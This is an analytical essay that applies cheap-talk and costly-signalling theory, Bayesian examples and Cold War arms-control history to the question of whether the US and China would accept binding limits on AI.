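# Costly signals and cheap talk in US and Chinese conduct in AI negotiations

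## How an act can reveal what a state intends

In international relations, a signal is a statement or act from which observers infer what a state intends. Signalling theory began in economics in the 1970s, with work on how employers judge applicants they do not know. Political scientists later adapted it to threats, alliances and arms control. According to the theory, an act is evidence of a state's intentions only to the extent that a state with different intentions would have been less likely to do it.

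Since 2023, the United States and China have both taken part in summits on AI and voted on AI resolutions at the United Nations. In 2024 they stated that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they revived a bilateral dialogue on AI and agreed to set up an alert channel, a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents. China has also founded an international body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It remains uncertain whether either government would accept a binding limit, meaning a restriction on its development or use of AI that its rival can check and that it cannot drop without consequences.

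Game theorists handle this kind of uncertainty by dividing states into two types: willing states, which would accept binding limits if their rival did, and unwilling states, which would not. The rival cannot observe a state's type and has to infer it from conduct, which is hard because both types gain from looking cooperative. A willing state wants its rival's trust because there will be no agreement without it. An unwilling state wants that trust because a rival that expects an agreement may slow its own programme or put off hostile measures. Third countries may also think better of a government that talks about safety. An observer should therefore expect both types to join talks and speak in favour of cooperation.

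### What costless statements can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the sender can make, and later go back on, without penalty. How much it reveals depends on what the sender and receiver want. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes two extremes. If both want the same thing, the sender has no reason to lie and talk can reveal everything. If the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, and the receiver can only say yes or no, talk reveals nothing, because every type of sender would choose whichever words produced a yes. The statement "We are ready to accept limits on AI" is close to the second extreme, because a government would want its rival to believe it whether or not it was true.

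In most dealings between states, the two sides' interests partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of such cases. In its model, a sender knows something that the receiver does not, and the two want similar but not identical responses to it. The receiver cannot believe an exact report, because the sender would shade it a little, but can believe a report that only says which of several broad ranges the fact lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative talk can be.

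Suppose an AI incident has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the government where it happened (the sender) knows the figure. The rival wants to match its response to the severity, while the sender wants a response 0.1 stronger than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response. Under these assumptions, the sender can credibly say only whether the severity is above or below 0.3. The rival then responds at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". At a severity of exactly 0.3, the sender would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. It prefers the response to "below" when the incident is less severe and the response to "above" when it is more severe. If the sender instead wants a response 0.25 stronger than the rival does, it can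 no longer credibly communicate even whether the severity is high or low.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. Because of this shared interest, warnings sent through an alert channel can carry information even between rivals who would not believe each other's promises.

Comparisons can also be informative. Wolitzky gives the case of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer learns nothing if the seller praises both, but the seller earns the same from either sale and so has no reason to misreport which is better. Hearing the ranking raises the chance of a purchase from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a government that says it would rather discuss nuclear command than AI model training may be telling the truth about its priorities. Its rival learns where an agreement is more likely, but still does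 not know whether the government would keep one.

### What a price adds

When interests diverge too far for talk to be informative, an observer has to look for acts that would be too costly for one type of state. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) works this out for an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is. In its numerical example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but a given amount costs the first group twice as much as the second. The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so being taken for productive raises any applicant's pay by 1.

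If the threshold is 1.5 units of education, the less productive would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't study. The more productive spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. The employer can then tell the groups apart by their diplomas alone. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1 everybody studies and above 2 nobody does, so the employer can't distinguish the groups by diploma.

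An act that divides the types in this way is a separating signal: a willing state would send it and an unwilling state would not. In the simplest case both types face the same price, and the condition for separation is

unwilling state's gain from trust < cost of the act < willing state's gain from trust.

If a rival's trust is worth 10 to a willing state and 6 to an unwilling one, only the willing state would give up 8 to win it, so doing so reveals which kind of state it is. The rival couldn't tell them apart if the act required giving up 2, because both would do it, or 12, because neither would.

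The willing state may not gain more from being trusted than the unwilling one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that the unwilling state gains more if it is on course for an overwhelming lead in AI, because an aggressive state that lulls its rivals wins the chance to dominate them later. Suppose trust is worth 15 to the unwilling state instead of 6. If a signal costs both states the same, any cost high enough to deter the unwilling state will then deter the willing one too, so the signal cannot distinguish them.

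The remedy is an act that costs the two types different amounts, as education did in Spence's example. Suppose inspections would cost a willing state 4, in lost secrecy and inconvenience, and an unwilling state 20, because inspectors would find the programme it means to hide. If the willing state would gain 10 from accepting inspections and the unwilling state 15, only the willing state would accept. In general, an act distinguishes the two types when it costs the willing state less than it would gain and the unwilling state more than it would gain. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) similarly emphasises that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one.

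Expense alone is thus a poor guide to a state's intentions. Heavy spending on hosting a summit does not show that a government is willing to cooperate if an unwilling government would have spent as much for the prestige.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists at first distinguished two kinds of costly signal, which Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by making a commitment costly to break later, typically by giving it in public. A leader sinks costs by immediately spending money that cannot be recovered, for example to mobilise troops.

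Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two mechanisms differ both in when the cost falls due, now or later, and in whether it depends on the state keeping its word. These two properties allow four combinations, of which the literature had named only two. Quek called the others instalment costs and reducible costs. An instalment cost is certain to fall due in the future, whatever the state does. A reducible cost is incurred at the start and partly recovered if the state keeps its word.

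Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The last column of the table gives their examples.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | If the state keeps its word | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
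| Sunk cost | At once | It recovers nothing | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | It pays all the same | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At once | It recovers part | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, work on AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

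Few real acts fit a single row. Quek's main illustration is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, which has a sunk construction cost and then needs upkeep for as long as it stands. Quek cites a US Department of Defense figure of $384 million in total for building the specialised weapons storage, and estimates that maintaining one base costs about $260 million a year. An inspection system for AI would also combine both kinds of cost, since a state would have to buy equipment at the outset and provide staff and access every year afterwards.

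A state may stop paying instalments, whereas sunk costs are already spent. Some future costs are inescapable, as when dismantling something would cost more than keeping it. Others depend on continued goodwill, and Quek points out that these may need a tied-hands commitment to support them. Inspections are an example. A government can admit inspectors this year and expel them next year, so the credibility of its promise of future access depends largely on the penalty for withdrawing it. Timing also affects how much an act reveals. When a government announces a testing centre, it has not yet sunk any costs, and until building starts observers have only its word that it will spend the money.

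Quek developed the idea of reducible costs for threats, so it has to be adapted for restraint. A state that builds bomb shelters in a crisis pays for them now and gets some of the value back if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. To signal restraint, a state must instead recover what it spent by holding back. Patell and Guest suggest that a state place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment.

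CSET's examples are best treated as possible costly signals. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down or fails to make good. This describes tied hands well but omits sunk and instalment costs, which the sender bears whether or not it follows through. In some examples, it is also unclear who bears the burden and why. Companies bear much of the burden of a registration rule for algorithms, and a government might want the rule only to control those companies. A state unwilling to agree limits with a rival would then adopt the rule as readily as a willing one.

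### When a statement or a vote ties hands

CSET classifies policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies as tying hands, which gives them more weight than they would carry as cheap talk. Much of what Washington and Beijing have done on AI consists of such statements and votes, so how much their conduct reveals about their intentions depends heavily on whether that classification is right.

An audience cost is the loss of standing, at home or abroad, that a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, because only those who mean to follow through stake their reputation, and on average they do better by tying hands than by sinking costs. Fearon noted the puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

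For a statement about AI to carry such a cost, somebody must be able to recognise a breach, and the audience must mind it. Almost any conduct is compatible with a pledge to develop AI "responsibly", but people could recognise a breach of a pledge to publish test results for every model above a stated size. The audience may mind a broken promise of restraint less than an abandoned threat. A public that wants its country to look strong may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but Yoder argues that a hawkish public has little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest similarly doubt that American voters would object to a broken promise that left the United States better off. Quek cites several studies which find that audience costs matter under authoritarian governments too, but the difficulty over promises to rivals would remain there as well.

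Foreign audiences can take over the role of punishing a state that breaks its promise, but Yoder's conditions for this are demanding. The state must have allies whose displeasure matters, and those allies must have somewhere else to go and must actually disapprove of the breach. An ally that fears the same rival may be relieved to see a promise of restraint lapse. For AI, the audience might also include the many countries that belong to neither camp and whose goodwill both Washington and Beijing want, though these countries have limited power to punish either.

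A vote for a resolution is cheap talk, even though it is formally recorded, if the resolution obliges nobody to do anything specific and its audiences would not notice or mind a breach. The same vote could tie the state's hands if the text named a checkable act and if governments that matter to the state had based their own policies on it. Each vote therefore has to be classified by its own text and audience.

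### Why reassurance is harder to signal than resolve

Most of the theory comes from the study of crises, in which a state wants its opponent to believe that it will fight. In negotiations on AI limits, a state needs to reassure the other side that it will hold back. Yoder gives reasons why the methods used to signal a willingness to fight often do not work for reassurance.

Threats and restraint differ in what an honest state risks by sending a strong signal. A state that really will fight loses nothing by making the strongest possible threat, because it will never face the penalty for backing down. Resolved states therefore make strong threats, and a weak threat reveals a lack of resolve. But a state that limits its forces or opens its facilities to reassure a rival exposes itself to that rival and to third parties, even if its intentions are good. In AI, for example, inspectors who can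 confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how its owner builds its models. A state willing to show restraint may decide that the risk is too great and offer only modest gestures, which an unwilling state can easily copy. Modest gestures are therefore ambiguous, unlike weak threats, and an observer should hesitate before reading one as proof of bad faith.

Changes in power also make intentions harder to read. A rising state has good reason to behave well while others can still hold it back, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder cites China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions was consistent with both benign intentions and a wish to grow without provoking opposition. AI extends the problem to the United States, because a country that pulls far ahead may no longer face the constraints under which it made its promises. Patell and Guest add that a state's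 intentions can change. Leaders leave office, and a signal that was honest when they sent it may not bind their successors. Leaders who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach.

It can also be hard to tell which goal an act serves. A government that supports a new international AI body may want limits, influence over technical standards, or markets for its companies. When trying to reassure a rival, a state unwilling to accept limits has a strong incentive to present such support as evidence of its intentions on the issue the rival cares about most. The terms of a proposal help a little in telling these goals apart. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible sign of a state's good intentions only if it favours the other side, because a hostile state would gladly sign one that improved its relative position. A proposal that would constrain the rival more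 than the state proposing it is therefore weak evidence that the state is willing to accept limits.

Yoder says explicitly that reassurance is still possible. The argument is also based on the kinds of signal that scholars have proposed, and Yoder treats how often states use each kind as an empirical question.

### How far one act should move an observer

Usually, some willing states refuse inspections and some unwilling ones accept them, so an observer can infer only the probability that a state is willing. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much to revise that probability in light of evidence. The numbers that follow are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or China.

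Imagine 1,000 states, of which 300 are willing and 700 are unwilling. Before seeing any evidence, an observer puts the chance that a given state is willing at 30%. Suppose that 95% of willing states and 90% of unwilling ones would issue a statement in favour of AI safety. That makes 285 willing and 630 unwilling states, or 915 in all. The chance that a state which issues the statement is willing is 285 out of 915, or about 31%, so the observer learns almost nothing from the statement.

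Suppose instead that a state admits inspectors, which 60% of willing states and 5% of unwilling ones would do. Of the 215 states that admit them, 180 are willing, so the probability that the state is willing rises to about 84%. Of the 785 that refuse, 120 are willing, so a refusal lowers the probability to about 15%.

| What the state does | Share of willing states that would do it | Share of unwilling states that would do it | Chance that it is willing (30% before) |
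|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the statement | 95% | 90% | About 31% |
| Withholds the statement | 5% | 10% | About 18% |
| Admits inspectors | 60% | 5% | About 84% |
| Refuses inspectors | 40% | 95% | About 15% |

When nearly everyone signs, as in the second row, a signature is uninformative, but a refusal is unusual and changes the estimate of a state's intent much more. How much it should change depends on why states refuse. A state willing to cooperate may refuse because it dislikes the wording or the forum, and if many do, a refusal is weaker evidence of unwillingness.

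All these results depend on the ratio between the share of willing states that take an action and the share of unwilling states that do. Willing states are very likely to make the statement, but it is weak evidence because unwilling states are almost as likely to make it. If inspectors were easy to fool and 30% of unwilling states were prepared to admit them, the probability that a state is willing would rise only to 46% after it accepted inspection. Good verification (checking that another state is keeping an agreement) therefore makes the decision to accept inspection more informative, even before any inspector arrives.

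Repeated statements are easy to overcount as evidence. Ten statements of the kind described would raise the probability from 30% to about 42% if they were independent, but they seldom are. A government that finds one declaration useful for its image will find the next nine useful for the same reason, so the tenth may add no evidence.

The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial estimate. An observer who began at 5% would reach only about 39% after the same inspections that took the first observer to 84%. Two analysts can therefore disagree about a state's intentions even when they agree on what it has done and how strongly its actions count as evidence.

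In practice, nobody knows the shares. The employer in Spence's model hires many people, sees how each performs and corrects mistaken beliefs. Observers of AI diplomacy have only two governments and a few years of conduct to study, with no confirmed cases of either type. They have to estimate what an unwilling state would do by reasoning about its interests, and they can reasonably disagree about the answer.

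### Four questions for each case

For any particular act by Washington or Beijing, the theory comes down to four questions.

1. What did the state do?
2. What did it cost?
3. Would an unwilling state have done it too?
4. What did the state do afterwards?

The observer should answer the first question from the text of a commitment or the record of an act, since governments tend to describe their own conduct generously. The text can show, for example, whether a government has promised to observe limits or only to discuss them. To judge cost, the observer needs to know which of the four kinds of cost applies, when it falls due and whether the government itself bears it.

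The third question matters most. To answer it, an observer has to list the best reasons an unwilling state would have had for the same act, such as prestige, delay, commercial advantage or embarrassing a rival, and ask whether they would have outweighed the act's drawbacks. If so, the act is consistent with willingness but is poor evidence for it.

Later conduct matters because three of the four kinds of cost depend on the future. When a state breaks a pledge, observers can see whether any audience punishes it, and when a government stops paying for an inspection system, they can see how firm its commitment was. A kept promise needs the same scrutiny as the original act, because observers learn little new from it if the state would have done the same thing anyway.

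## Which signals observers believe

A costly signal works only if the receiving state notices the cost and draws the right conclusion. Political scientists have used experiments and archives to study how observers interpret these costs. Nearly all of this research concerns threats, so its findings may not fully apply to promises of restraint.

### Whether people respond to costs

The most direct test is a signalling game that Quek had people play for money in 2016, some online and some in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Quek set the cost of the signal so that, in theory, only senders who meant to fight would pay it, and receivers should have treated payment as proof of that intent. Senders behaved roughly as predicted, with the more resolved more likely to pay. But receivers were just as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. Even a threat that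 cost nothing deterred 51% of those who received one online and 56% in the laboratory.

Quek then tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, recruited in December 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each respondent read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

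| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Rise from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 (not statistically significant) |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

For three of the four kinds of costly signal, a small cost was no more convincing than none. Ratings fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. Reducible costs were the exception, perhaps because respondents found it natural that X would want its money back.

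Instalment costs were the least convincing signal, and Quek suggests that people discount future costs. If governments do the same, a promise to pay for AI inspections over many years may persuade a rival less than its total cost would suggest, at least until the state has made some of the payments.

The ranking of the four kinds of signal is uncertain. A threat that costs nothing is the same in all four experiments, but it scored 4.45 with the tied-hands wording and 3.11 with the reducible-cost wording. That gap is nearly three times the effect of a high tied-hands cost. Because Quek assigned respondents to the experiments at random, the difference in wording probably caused it. At a cost of 10 the two kinds scored almost the same, so reducible costs seem more effective mainly because their scores started lower.

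Quek also told respondents exactly what the signal cost and left the countries unnamed so that opinions of real states would not affect the answers. A government judging a rival's AI policy has to work out the cost itself and already has an opinion of the rival.

### Leaders and their advisers

Ordinary Americans may not read signals the way a president or a general secretary would. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) therefore reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs each made a state look more resolved to both the politicians and the public. But the politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience.

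Other evidence suggests that surveys of the public are a reasonable guide to leaders. Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pooled 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing politicians or officials with ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between them. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2021) asked Americans to judge the resolve of countries that differed in several respects at once. Respondents gave weight to signals, but also to each country's military capabilities, stakes and past behavior.

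Leaders also seldom interpret signals by themselves. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) found that small groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when new information arrived. If the same holds for judgements of good faith, a cabinet that starts out distrustful will be harder to persuade than its members would be separately.

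Another error is reactive devaluation, thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it, and group discussion does not seem to correct it. In three large experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues found that groups were as prone to such biases as individuals, and that more diverse groups were no less biased.

Advisers' views matter too. Jost, Kertzer, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, after accounting for the president's own views. The same Chinese offer on AI might therefore get a different response from another administration, or from the same administration after a change of advisers.

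### What persuaded governments in past crises

Katagiri and Min (2019), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, statistically analyzed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city. They measured how Soviet actions, public statements and private statements affected the White House's assessment of Soviet resolve. Actions had the most influence, followed by private statements and then public ones.

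The finding that private statements were more credible than public ones is hard to reconcile with the theory of audience costs, which implies that a public statement should be more credible because going back on it hurts a leader politically. Katagiri and Min argue that officials receive far more information than they can absorb, and that public statements are full of noise, while a private message can be precise and addressed to one reader. On this evidence, what American and Chinese officials tell each other in closed talks could matter more than what they sign at summits. But the evidence comes from one crisis and one receiving government, and the question was whether Moscow would fight, which is easier to signal than restraint.

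*Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo 2014) examines longer-term judgements of intentions, using British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the views of the Soviet Union held in the United States under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Political leaders and their intelligence services relied on different indicators. Leaders trusted their own theories and vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's weapons and forces, which they had the staff and methods to count.

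For AI, the equivalent of counting missiles would be counting chips and data centres. These counts indicate what a state could build but are weak evidence of whether it would accept limits. A warm summit might reassure a leader even if the other side gave up nothing. One part of a government could therefore become more trusting while another kept its earlier view.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that preparations may persuade an observer if they seem to be more than a show. Quek, drawing on a history by Fursenko and Naftali, notes that President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba does not seem to have convinced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, immediately. Shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a peaceful settlement, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. A government has little reason to give such an order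 unless it thinks war is possible. Khrushchev also had reports that American forces were on high alert and that the United States was about to intervene in Cuba, so it is impossible to say how much the hospital report influenced him.

A comparable sign of restraint in AI might be a budget for hosting inspectors or an order for laboratories to prepare for them. An unwilling state could fake these, but only by misleading many of its own officials or spending money on preparations it did not intend to use.

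### A rival who expects bad faith

Even a costly concession can fail to reassure observers who distrust the sender. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals most changed the minds of the people who had needed reassurance least, which drove opinions further apart.

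People who start from different estimates can move by different amounts without being biased, as in the earlier example of inspections. The distrustful observer is biased when they also interpret the act less generously. Suppose the observer who began at 5% suspects that inspectors are easy to fool, and so believes that 30% of unwilling states would admit them, rather than 5%. Seeing a state admit inspectors then raises the observer's estimate to just under 10%, instead of 39%.

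In the extreme case, an observer takes no concession as evidence of good intentions. Holsti (1962), in *The Belief System and National Images*, studied John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. When Soviet behaviour became less hostile, Dulles attributed this to weakness and kept the same low opinion of Soviet intentions. In 1956, after Moscow announced a large cut in its army, he suggested that the men released might make nuclear weapons.

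Dulles's suspicion was not absurd, since a state can cut one kind of force to build another. A state facing a suspicious rival needs to find out which hidden motive the rival suspects and choose an act that this motive could not explain. If Washington thinks that Beijing supports limits on AI only to gain time to catch up, more Chinese speeches in favour of limits will fit that suspicion. The suspicion would be much harder to maintain if China accepted inspections that would expose any secret attempt to catch up.

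American and Chinese citizens seem prone to this kind of distrust. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran matching survey experiments in the two countries. In a security dilemma, each side acts to defend itself without seeing that the other finds its actions threatening. Both publics showed signs of such thinking, and Chinese respondents showed them more strongly. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they favoured, but often towards escalation. This weakens the common hope that more contact and mutual understanding will by themselves make assurances believable. The experiments were not about AI, and the publics might react differently to that issue.

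Observers may attribute a company's signals to its government. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 analysis by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that view is still common, an American promise about what the government will do with AI may not reassure Beijing while American companies continue to race ahead, even if those companies are acting on their own.

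Patell and Guest cite Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, for the finding that assurances are more credible when they come from a state with a reputation for restraint, and describe two possible reasons. A rival may be more inclined to believe a state that has kept its word before, or it may reason that such a state would not want to lose its good name. Reputation is little help at the start of a relationship in which each side expects bad faith. A government in that position can build a reputation only by first keeping smaller promises that it would have been tempted to break.

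### Audience costs in a one-party state

A public pledge by China constrains its leaders only if somebody can punish them for breaking it. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that senior figures in the party or the army can do this without elections, provided that they can act together against the leader and foreign governments can see this. One-party states usually met these conditions, but personal dictatorships did not. Weeks tested the argument on military disputes since 1946, using how often targets fought back to measure whether they had believed the threats. Targets fought back about as often against most kinds of autocracy as against democracies, and more often against personal dictatorships.

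Downes and Sechser (2012) objected in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* that many disputes in the standard data involved no explicit threat, so the target's response could not show whether it believed one. This weakens Weeks's test but not the view that democracies lack a special advantage, because Downes and Sechser also found none when they looked only at explicit threats. In the 2021 experiment on resolve, Americans even judged democracies less resolved than autocracies. Audience costs also may not matter much under any system. Quek cites Trachtenberg (2012), who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

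The Chinese public can be an audience too. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that Beijing can show resolve by allowing nationalist protests, which are risky to tolerate and become costly to suppress. Beijing allowed them in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It prevented them in 2001 to keep room for compromise after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. But *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) found in a survey experiment that Chinese leaders could reduce public disapproval of a retreat by justifying it in certain ways, for example by appealing to China's image of itself as a peaceful country.

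Nationalists do little to make a promise to limit AI credible, since they have no more reason than American hawks to mind if their government breaks a promise to a rival. They might object to the promise itself, in which case making it would hurt the government politically at home, but that would give the government no reason to keep its word afterwards.

That leaves the party elite, whose power to punish the leader may have shrunk. Shirk (2018) argued in *The Return to Personalistic Rule* that Xi Jinping had dismantled much of the collective leadership that once constrained China's top leader. If so, China has moved towards the type of regime that Weeks found least able to make credible threats.

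American leaders face elections, but audience costs restrain them only if they expect voters to punish them. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer, Busby, Monten and colleagues, compares surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public conducted between 2004 and 2024. The professionals thought the public was more inward-looking than it was, and in a separate experiment they underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. A president who made the same mistake might expect little public backlash for breaking an AI agreement, even if an international body condemned the breach. Beijing would then be right to give little weight to the president's fear of voters, even if the breach would in fact anger them.

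## Cold War acts that persuaded and signatures that misled

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, when the Reagan administration tended to treat Soviet arms proposals as propaganda. By 1991 most of that distrust had gone. The record of Gorbachev's offers and American officials' reactions is about the best evidence there is on how a state reassures a hostile rival. During the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly breaking the biological weapons treaty it had signed in 1972.

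### A pause in nuclear testing

In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States to do the same. The pause began on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was to last until 1 January. The Press reported in *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985) that Reagan refused because he thought the United States needed to carry out tests the Soviets had already done. If Reagan was right, Moscow gave up little by pausing, and an American pause would have preserved a Soviet lead.

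Reagan also made a gesture, inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to measure the yield of an American test with any instruments they liked, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1985). The Soviet government did not accept.

On 5 December Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the pause, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. The offer was vague, but Time magazine reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, because Soviet governments had refused for 25 years to let foreigners into their most sensitive military sites.

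The United States still did not agree to stop testing. In August 1986 Gorbachev extended the Soviet pause to 1 January 1987, and the State Department replied that a moratorium was not in American security interests, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. Analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the US government, thought Gorbachev was aiming the announcement mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. Their assessment appeared in a confidential digest (FBIS 1986), so it was not written for the press.

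By then the pause had become a better signal. American tests continued, so Moscow gave up more with each month it did not test. The Soviet Union had finished a round of tests shortly before the pause, which could explain five months without testing more easily than nearly seventeen. But the Soviet Union could resume testing whenever it chose, and it did so in February 1987.

Gorbachev resented being accused of propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, quotes him asking visiting members of Congress in April 1986 why Washington did not test his intentions by accepting his proposals. Accepting a proposal would have been a fair test only if Washington could detect a breach and would not be seriously harmed if he was lying.

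### Missiles and inspectors

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side also let the other's inspectors onto its territory.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains how inspection became acceptable. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Moscow refused. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. Such an offer is cheap talk as long as the other side is sure to refuse it.

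From 1986 the Americans asked for less inspection. Inspectors would have access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their army objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets.

Inspection was therefore a fairly small burden for an honest Soviet government. Accepting it was still informative, because it would have been a much larger burden for a government that planned to keep forbidden missiles. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988. A few days later, in Moscow, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire. He said no, he had been talking about another era.

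### The troop cuts of December 1988

The INF Treaty left the Soviet army in Europe as large as before. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, whatever the West did. He also said he would disband six tank divisions and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, said the announcement made it more credible that Soviet policy was truly defensive. Fred Iklé, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (1988), "This isn't hard evidence yet. This is a speech." He said that removing units and dismantling equipment would be evidence.

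The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put Soviet forces at about 5.1 million, so the cut was roughly a tenth. The conservative think tank pointed out that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits anyway, that it would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and that the men released might come from construction brigades. These were good points, because each gave a way that a state unwilling to reduce its military strength could have made the same announcement.

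Some officials in the incoming administration of George H. W. Bush suspected a plot to divide NATO. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) also show Italian officials complaining that they would struggle to maintain defence spending if the public felt less threatened. Bush asked for time to review policy, and the Archive judges that this lost at least a year of possible arms reductions. In October 1989 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates US intelligence assessments, was reporting on the state of the withdrawals, the hard evidence that Iklé had asked for. Over the next few months Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

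### Kydd's explanation

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance around these events. The central result of his *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A state that makes a concession does not know whether its rival will reciprocate or take advantage. If only a trustworthy state would take that risk, making the concession shows that the state is trustworthy.

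Suppose a willing state that withdraws tank divisions gains 10 if its rival reciprocates and loses 6 if the rival exploits the gap. An unwilling state gains only 6 or loses 12 in the same two cases, because it gives up forces it had hoped to use for coercion. If the rival is equally likely to do either, the willing state expects to gain 2 and the unwilling one to lose 3, so only the willing state withdraws.

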